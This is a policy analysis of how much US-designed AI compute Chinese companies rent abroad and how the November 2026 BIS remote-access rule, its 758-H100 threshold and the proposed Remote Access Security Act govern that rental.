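For the April estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave each known or reported foreign cluster a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered deals and simulated many combinations. The largest uncertainty came from a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. ChinaTalk then compared the result with the compute inside China: about 904,000 H100 equivalents in Chinese-made chips, 460,000 in legally imported chips and 452,000 in smuggled chips. On those figures, Chinese companies rented about 0.57 units of compute abroad for every unit they had at home. If the domestic total is right, the range for rented compute implies that it made up between a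 quarter and a half of their total.

A second ChinaTalk article independently reached about the same total, 2.8 million, by starting from how much compute Chinese models would need. This supports the total, but not the split between foreign and domestic chips. The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using Epoch's central estimate instead of ChinaTalk's lowers the rented share only from 36 to 34 per cent.

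King (2026) estimated an upper and a lower limit in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* She started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those that went to China, to companies without cloud services, and to frontier developers in the United States. This left an upper limit of about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies cannot plausibly be using most of these chips, because customers worldwide compete for them. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and King considers it more likely if the reports are accurate.

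Chinese companies did not necessarily rent less when ChinaTalk's estimate fell from 36 to 20 per cent. ChinaTalk used a new model in November, and if 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than double the April figure. It also estimates that sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but does not give its method.

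ChinaTalk's November figure of 1.2 million H100 equivalents roughly matches an estimate based on electricity use. Before the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's large cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies almost 2 gigawatts at the start of the forecast period. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 700,000 H100 equivalents for 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, 2 gigawatts would support about 1.3 million H100 equivalents.

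Counting H100 equivalents probably understates how useful the rented chips are for training, because Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speeds and much of the domestic compute is in small clusters. ChinaTalk therefore also counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, where rented compute makes up a third of the total. For inference, counting H100 equivalents probably overstates how useful the rented chips are compared with those in China. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold to China count as only 224,000 H100s, although an H20 can serve users faster than an H100 because of its memory.

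Network delays between China and foreign data centres do not prevent large-scale training if the whole run takes place abroad. ChinaTalk's April article suggested that these delays would prevent it, but the November article treats rented clusters as suitable for frontier training.

### Whether single deals are large enough

Compute equivalent to 1.2 million H100s would be of limited use for frontier training if it were split among hundreds of small contracts. Tan raises this objection about INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The objection seems to apply much less to the larger deals. The table shows how long the chips in each of these deals would take to complete training runs of three sizes, assuming that they average 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed and that a B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

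| Deal | H100 equivalents | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 5,750 | 3.5 months | 17 months | 7 years |
| Tencent, Japan | 37,500 | 16 days | 2.5 months | 13 months |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 7 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Tencent and Oracle (cancelled) | 100,000 to 250,000 | 3 to 6 days | 12 to 29 days | 2 to 5 months |

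The estimate for the Oracle deal is a range because the chip type was not reported. The low end assumes H100s and the high end assumes B200s. Each row also assumes that all the chips are in one place on a fast network, which the reports do not establish.

Tan is right about INF Tech. But ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10²⁶ FLOP as of October 2026, and Tencent's Japanese chips could complete a run of that size in under three months, so a single existing deal is big enough for China's largest known training runs. Matching Grok 4 in a reasonable time would take a contract like those ByteDance planned and Tencent lost. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest American developers have probably exceeded by now, would take Aolani's 36,000 chips almost 11 months.

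Some of the sites hold more compute than any of these contracts covers. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. Because the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100 equivalents in ten months, those three must average more than 200,000 each. A tenant using an entire site of that size could repeat Grok 4's training run in under two and a half months.

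Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that tenants may share rented capacity with other customers and that installation depends on the operator's schedule. Despite these limits, Chinese companies were already negotiating for systems with Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

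## When renting computing power counts as an export

On the usual reading of US law, deals like Tencent's in Japan were legal when the companies made them. As late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) advised that US export controls did not generally stop data centres from selling computing power to customers who could not have bought the chips. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for much of this rental, and claimed that some of it had been illegal since 2023.

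### The chip, its use and the service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, which can be products, software or technical know-how. A re-export sends an item from one foreign country to another, while an in-country transfer changes who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Because the act does not mention remote access, BIS has to connect any restriction on renting computing power to an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer.

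Suppose an American supplier sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai. The US government could try to intervene in several ways:

- **Control the chip.** The supplier needs a licence to ship the servers, depending on where they are going and who will receive them.
- **Control its use after export.** The data centre may keep the servers but needs permission for certain uses. BIS can put such a limit in the export licence or in a general rule.
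- **Control the service.** Anyone who sells computing time to the developer needs a licence, wherever the servers are and however they got there.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* required buyers of certain chips to prevent unauthorised remote access to them.

A control on use and a control on the service can stop the same rental, but they have different legal foundations. A control on use applies to an exported item. When a data centre starts renting its servers to a forbidden customer, BIS can call the change an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not moved. A control on the service requires no such change, but authority for it is much harder to find in the 2018 act.

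### BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing

BIS first addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 it concluded that a provider is not the exporter when customers use its computers to create technical data and then send the data abroad. In 2011 it added that the provider therefore did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it advised that letting people run software online, without downloading it, was not an export of the software.

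BIS reasoned that a provider of computing power does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user, so the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But Latham & Watkins stress that each BIS opinion answered a particular set of facts and that BIS never meant the opinions as complete rules for the cloud. A provider could still break the law by giving a customer access to controlled technical information over the network, and Americans who supported certain activities could need a licence even if they exported nothing.

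BIS wrote all the opinions before the chip controls of 2022. At the time, it worried mainly about engineering data and software leaving a rented computer, and much less about what the computer's speed might let a foreign customer do.

### The 2023 rule and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It required a licence to export advanced chips to most third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Such an entity is called a covered company below.

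The rule clearly applied if Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary bought servers for itself. Whether it also applied when a Singaporean cloud company bought the same servers and rented them to Alibaba depended on what "for" meant. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS had not expressly included computing power delivered as a service.

In 2024 the government tried to act through cloud companies instead. Benesch describes a proposed rule that would have made providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) identify their foreign customers. IaaS is the rental of basic computing resources on which customers install their own software. The government proposed the rule in response to malicious cyber activity. Identifying customers would not by itself have stopped a Chinese developer from renting chips, but it would have made a later restriction easier to enforce.

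The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. It exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of certain closed AI models.

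Both parts could have limited rental. Fewer chips would have reached the countries where Chinese developers rent them, and a developer that trained a model abroad might have needed a licence to bring the weights home. But on 14 May 2025, the day before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule.

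The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for covered companies, which applied to the fastest class of chips, into another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too, as LexBlog explains. A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that exporters still needed a licence to supply covered companies anywhere outside the United States.

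The guidance did not mention rental, but it allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to go on using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the regulations. An operator with Chinese tenants could easily have taken this as permission to keep renting to them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 act covers, which would settle whether BIS can control the service. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

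The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It includes negligent access, so a company could be liable for something it should have noticed, although criminal penalties would still require proof of the usual level of intent.

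RASA would not by itself ban any rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans but would not need their approval.

Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower Senate version in December 2025. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the bill covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), only items on the US control list, and only customers connected to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also gives examples of dangerous uses, such as training models that could help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

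IAPS, a think tank, considers the Senate text too narrow because it covers only IaaS. A developer can also rent a managed service, known as platform as a service, in which the provider supplies the training software as well as the chips. A Chinese company could train the same model this way without falling under the Senate text, so IAPS recommends including such platforms.

The House text has the opposite problem. It seems to cover finished software that people use online, including AI models, so BIS could use it to restrict who may use an American chatbot. The Commerce Department has already tested its existing powers in this area with a letter to Anthropic that required a licence to export the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. IAPS says it is unclear whether the letter covered people who use a model online without receiving its weights, but Anthropic shut off access.

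RASA had not become law by 18 November 2026 and was last reported to be in the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill became more likely to include chip controls in November, when members of both parties pushed for stricter ones. If RASA does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

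### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in the United States, for example in Virginia, and BIS cannot treat the rental as an export. Nor can BIS treat it as an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country. The November 2026 rule doesn't cover these rentals either. It applies to American cloud companies' data centres in Malaysia but, as National Law Review notes, not to their data centres in the United States.

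| Instrument | Rental in third countries | Rental inside the United States | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | Disputed | No | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Indirectly, through limits on chips and weights | Possibly, if controlled weights left the country | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| November 2026 rule | Yes, above a threshold | No | In force |
| RASA, House text | Yes, once BIS writes regulations | Yes, once BIS writes regulations | Passed by the House only |
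| RASA, Senate text | Yes, but only for IaaS | Apparently yes, but only for IaaS | Not passed |

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent some chips in the United States, although there is much less public information about this than about their rentals in Southeast Asia. He suspects they prefer third countries because American agencies have more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence inside the United States. A rule that blocks only rentals abroad could still push them towards American data centres, so he would block both at once.

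### Was some rental already illegal?

In the November 2026 rule, BIS argued that the 2023 requirement already applied to some rented chips. It gave the example of a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was a covered company, and defined such a user as one that uses more than half of the computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS also urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

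On this reading, the 36,000 chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance would probably have needed a licence even before November 2026. The order was much larger than Aolani's existing business, so ByteDance would have used far more than half of its computing power. A Chinese start-up renting a tenth of a large data centre would not have triggered the licence requirement, however many chips that tenth contained.

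BIS's position is defensible. If a company buys servers because a particular tenant has reserved them for five years, those servers are "for" that tenant in the ordinary sense of the word. The earlier advice on cloud computing does not directly contradict this, because it dealt with whether a provider exports anything by selling computing time, while the 2023 rule dealt with whether a supplier needs a licence to ship the hardware. The supplier could need a licence even if the provider exports nothing.

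Lawyers have still objected to BIS's position, which National Law Review calls retroactive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's statements about earlier deployments as "contestable". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to a gap that had let foreign users reach this computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a ban dating from 2023.

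BIS's own conduct also counts against its reading. According to WilmerHale, the agency supported RASA, apparently believing that it needed a change in the law. It did not explain its reading in the May 2026 guidance, even though the guidance dealt with the same requirement. Members of Congress also assumed that rental was legal. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access", and McCormick said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for it.

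The politicians were arguing for a bill rather than interpreting the 2023 rule, so their remarks are weak evidence of what the rule meant. BIS's silence is more damaging to the claim, because a company facing a penalty could argue that it had no fair warning of a 50 per cent test that BIS explained only three years later. The claim may still change behaviour without a court case, since a supplier that sold servers for a large Chinese tenant now has to consider reporting itself.

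There is separate doubt about whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the authority to issue the new rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the restriction a "logical extension" of the existing controls on chips. BIS says that officials in the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

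BIS has its strongest case when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will serve covered companies, because the shipment is plainly an export. If an existing data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant, BIS can point to a change of use. Its case is weaker against a data centre that has served the same tenant for years, because nobody is exporting anything and the use has not changed. The rule gives such data centres 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that BIS did not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. RASA would remove most of this uncertainty.

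### The case for restricting rental

Supporters of a restriction first argue that the rules should treat renting and buying alike. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". BIS fears models that could help to design weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation, and a developer could train such models on rented machines.

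Opponents of a rental ban can reply that a chip ban is useful even without one. Tan notes that some military applications, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site. A provider can also cut off a tenant, but this limits training less than it seems to, because the developer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

IAPS calculates that if China rented 670,000 H100 equivalents, the low end of King's estimate, its total access to advanced AI compute would rise by about 60 per cent. This supports the view that rental is too large a gap in export controls to ignore, though extra compute does not translate directly into faster progress on frontier models.

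The two sides also disagree about how foreign access to American computing power affects American business. Nvidia argues that this access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of a restriction answer that it helps Chinese companies catch up with American AI developers and take their customers. Both could be true, because Nvidia would gain the revenue and other American companies would face the competition.

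### Lost intelligence and leverage

Renting computing power to Chinese developers may help American intelligence agencies learn about their work. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The US would lose this intelligence if it cut the developers off or drove them to providers outside its reach. Tan considers the value of the intelligence an open question.

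Supporters of a restriction have a good reply to the intelligence argument, at least for third countries. If Chinese companies choose foreign data centres partly to avoid American surveillance, Washington learns less from those rentals than opponents assume. Many of the providers, such as Aolani, are not American either. A licensing system could also give Washington information, because applicants have to disclose who the customer is. The intelligence argument is stronger for data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not cover.

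Tan's other main argument for restraint is that the United States can use this leverage only once. While Chinese developers depend on rented American chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off in a crisis. Once it cuts them off, they have a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips, and an offer to restore access is worth less each year.

Supporters answer that the leverage was shrinking anyway, because Beijing was already pressing its companies to use domestic chips. They also expect a rental restriction to increase Washington's leverage over chip sales, because Chinese companies that cannot rent the best chips would place more value on permission to buy slightly slower ones. Tan adds that RASA could be useful as a threat even if BIS never wrote a regulation under it. The November 2026 rule has used up only part of that threat, because BIS judges licence applications case by case and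 could become stricter or more lenient.

### Retaliation and the host countries

Opponents of a restriction also fear retaliation. When BIS extended its export controls in 2025 to majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on its restricted lists, China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93 per cent, and American defence companies need those magnets. After a truce, BIS suspended the subsidiary rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

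This episode looks more like a warning about controls than a success, because the United States gave up a new rule to secure a supply of rare earths that it had before it introduced the rule. Supporters of controls see a successful bargain. American tariffs had also provoked China, so the rule may not fully explain its reaction. Beijing might not react as strongly to every control, especially one that gives its own chipmakers more customers.

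Host countries also object, because they stand to lose revenue from Chinese tenants and resent American rules about what companies may do with equipment on their soil. The November 2026 rule adds to the grievance by making it harder to supply advanced chips to a Malaysian cloud company, for example, than to an American competitor operating in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent company and the supplier reports the shipment.

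Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, and eventually towards Chinese technical standards. The lost business could be significant, because Southeast Asia's market for leased data-centre space is expected to grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. He concedes that Chinese suppliers currently have too few chips to export.

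Washington is relying on pressure as well as that shortage. BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may persuade a government that wants Nvidia's chips for its own industry to cooperate, but they also give that government a reason to look for another supplier.

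## The November 2026 rule and the work it still permits

The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. Below that limit, a Chinese developer can still rent chips abroad and run many experiments without a licence, but it cannot train a frontier model in any useful amount of time.

BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on chip shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

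### Who needs a licence

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the combined TPP of all the chips in a group). The requirement also covers servers containing the chips, and related software and technology. It applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

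Chinese companies are the main target, but the rule also covers companies from Macau and about two dozen other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The licence requirement continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later lets a Chinese developer use 1,000 of them. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must therefore tell the recipient that a later change of this kind would need one. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for particular items, customers or destinations.

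American cloud companies get no exception for their data centres abroad. Oracle, which runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, needs a licence to keep doing so, just as a Malaysian company would.

Building the chips into a foreign-made server makes no difference either. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

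The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre may need a licence because of a customer with no Chinese owner, if that customer trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. Providing models could cover a lot of ordinary business. For example, if a Singaporean developer trained a translation model on 1,000 rented H100s and supplied it to a Chinese retailer, the data centre it rented from might need a licence.

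### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the number needed to exceed the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review (2026) makes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
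| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

News reports give different figures for the threshold because they count different chips. VOA gives about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, which matches the B200, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or H200s.

The threshold is low by earlier standards. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that much computing power every year without a licence.

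TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips covered companies can use, but not how long they can use them. It is less clear whose chips count towards the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as computing power supplied to "a" company from a restricted country, and advises operators to track that power for each group of related customers. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster refer to companies in the plural, which suggests that the chips used by all covered customers are added together. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups that each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre would together require a licence.

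A small rental can also fall under the 2023 requirement, which BIS says applies when a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 800 H100s rents 500 of them to a Chinese start-up, the rental is below the new threshold but, on BIS's reading, still falls under the 2023 requirement.

### What a developer can do below the threshold

To convert the threshold into training compute, divide it by 16 bits. This gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they perform:

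(7.5 × 10¹⁷) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a ninth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Training at 8 bits could at most double the figure. The table shows how long a cluster just below the threshold would take to complete training runs of various sizes at the same 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
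| Test model with 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 minutes |
| Test model with 10 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 23 days |
| DeepSeek V3, final run | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The times for the smallest models are averages, because a one-billion-parameter model could not make full use of 757 chips and a developer would train many at once. In 90 days the developer could train about 190 models with 10 billion parameters, which is plenty for comparing mixtures of training text or changes to a model's design.

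DeepSeek V3's place in the table is more surprising, because the model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. A developer could repeat its final training run in a data centre that wouldn't need a licence under the new threshold. At the training speed per chip that DeepSeek actually achieved, the run would take five months rather than four. But V3 used unusually little compute for its quality, and its final run used less than a hundredth as much as Grok 4's.

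Only some scaling-law runs fit below the threshold, and the largest, which are the most informative about the final run, are the hardest to fit. A developer preparing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need more than a year to complete a single test at a hundredth of that size while staying just below the threshold. The fixed threshold will also become more restrictive if test runs keep growing along with the models they predict.

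Inference needs less computing power per token than training, so a small cluster can produce a lot of synthetic data. A model like DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate each one. At 5 per cent utilisation, a cluster just below the threshold would generate about 500,000 tokens a second, or a trillion in a little over three weeks, which would be a useful addition to a training set of 15 trillion. The same cluster could generate rollouts or evaluate new versions of a model, and could fine-tune a model on a billion tokens in well under an hour. But it could not support a popular chatbot, which may need tens of thousands of chips at busy times.

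### Single experiments and whole research programmes

Most individual experiments fit below the threshold, but a large developer's experiments together exceed it, so the rule can still restrict them.

At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s cost about $13 million a year. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, or about $190 million a year at that rate. The cost of a rental just below the threshold would therefore equal about 7 per cent of MiniMax's spending, and less than 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A university group or a new start-up could do all its research within the limit, but ByteDance or Alibaba could do little more than run occasional tests.

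The deals journalists have reported were all well above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold if they are B200s. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan are 45 times the threshold, and the 36,000 that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance are 108 times. If BIS refused licences for all three, the tenants would lose experiments as well as any final training runs.

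Small rentals could matter more than their size suggests, because a developer that loses most of its foreign chips can choose which experiments to keep running abroad. It could use the remaining Nvidia chips for the work that is hardest to move to Huawei's, such as testing a method that depends on Nvidia's software, and do the rest at home. But results from the Nvidia chips may not carry over to a final run on Huawei chips.

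### Linked data centres and independent jobs

BIS applies the threshold to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which are separate facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. If a cloud company manages its buildings in Johor and Jakarta as one pool of chips, BIS would add together what the company rents to covered tenants in both.

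This works best against a single training run spread over several sites. The sites have to exchange model updates throughout the run, even with a method like DiLoCo that greatly reduces the traffic between them. They therefore operate as one system and seem to fit the definition, although it is less certain that a connection set up by the tenant would count as linking the data centres themselves.

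Unlike a large training run, independent experiments need no connection between sites. The definition of linked data centres concerns how facilities share resources, so it could still cover these experiments if both clusters belonged to the same pool. But it does not appear to cover clusters rented from unrelated providers that share only a customer. Aggregation therefore narrows the difference in how the rule affects experiments and large training runs, but does not remove it.

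How much compute could remain available this way? Malaysia has 117 data centres, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If none were linked and each rented covered companies the most it could below the threshold, the total would be:

117 × 757 ≈ 89,000 H100 equivalents

That is about 7 per cent of the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies were renting abroad in November. The real figure would be far lower, because many of the 117 have few or no AI chips and large operators have several sites each. If the threshold applied to each covered company separately, more would be possible, up to the point where the 50 per cent test applied. Either way, scattered small rentals look like a poor replacement for the large clusters, though they could support a good deal of research.

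Aggregation also creates work for operators that do not want to help anyone exceed the threshold. A large cloud company may serve thousands of customers from a shared pool in several countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computing power they rent to covered customers from the rest. It also sees the threshold and the aggregation method as important subjects for comments to BIS.

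### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre does not need a licence for computing power used only by a "commercial recommender system". The rule defines this as a tool that companies design and use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Examples include systems that suggest products in an online shop or choose the next video on a social media app. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

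The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, which probably uses chips in Johor both to recommend videos and to train language models. It would cover clusters used only to recommend videos, but not those also used to train Doubao. To use the exception, the supplier has to report to BIS the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out.

The scope of the exception is uncertain. The regulation excludes qualifying recommender systems from the licence requirement, but Katten points out that the explanatory preamble, which is not part of the regulation, allows operators to continue serving such systems for only 90 days without a licence. The regulation would normally carry more weight, but Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

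Telling recommender work from model training is also hard. Both can run on the same chips, and modern recommender systems need training too. A data centre operator can measure how much power a cluster draws and how much data its chips exchange, but neither proves what a customer is doing. Inspecting the customer's code or data would settle more cases, but providers generally promise not to. The exception therefore relies heavily on what the customer declares and on the supplier being willing to question unlikely claims, such as a recommender system that needs far more computing power than its app's user numbers would suggest.

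### Existing rentals and new licences

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the whole rule would take effect after 90 days, but that period applies only to existing rentals.

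Ninety days is about as long as a large training run takes. A developer in the middle of one on 19 November may therefore have time to finish it and copy the weights home before losing access to the cluster. This is less certain for data centres with one dominant Chinese tenant, because BIS claims that the 2023 requirement already applied to some rentals and might say that these data centres should have had a licence all along.

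BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on most direct sales to Chinese companies. Katten notes that BIS still reviews those sales under a presumption of denial. In principle, BIS could license a bank's fraud-detection system and refuse a cluster for pretraining, even if both used the same number of chips. It could also attach conditions to a license. But delay can have the same effect as refusal, as when BIS returned Alibaba's and ByteDance's H200 applications without action.

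Divisions within the administration make its decisions harder to predict. VOA reports that President Trump described "two different views" on how to approach Megaspeed, one friendlier and the other willing to risk a confrontation, and called both acceptable. If officials are similarly divided over licences, applications filed a few months apart could have different outcomes.

A separate part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert chips from these countries to China. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between approved organisations. For the first five countries, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls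 are, and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to a separate article in National Law Review (2026).

Recipients in the five countries with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction. The monthly reports must list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the number of units. The exemption covers only the shipment, so an American company can install chips in Malaysia without this licence but still needs one to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer.

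This part of the rule also limits small rentals. If a Malaysian cloud company wanted to rent 500 H100s to a Chinese start-up, the rental would be below the threshold, but the company would need a licence to import new chips for it. Until it got one, it could use only the chips it already had. BIS could therefore learn about the company's tenants, and possibly refuse the licence, even when no tenant exceeded the threshold.

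### Knowing the customer's customers

BIS relies on suppliers and data centres to do most of the checking. A server maker has to collect information on how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether any have direct or indirect Chinese owners, and be able to give it to BIS. Under US export rules, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Jones Day stresses that a data centre's refusal to provide the information counts as a warning sign. If the supplier ships without resolving that warning sign, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

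The presumption makes wilful ignorance risky for suppliers such as Nvidia and Dell, which have large American businesses to lose. It is much weaker when a supplier receives convincing but false answers, because the fault then lies with the data centre or its customer, which may have no staff or property in the United States. BIS can stop such a company from receiving more American chips, but it has little direct control over the ones already installed.

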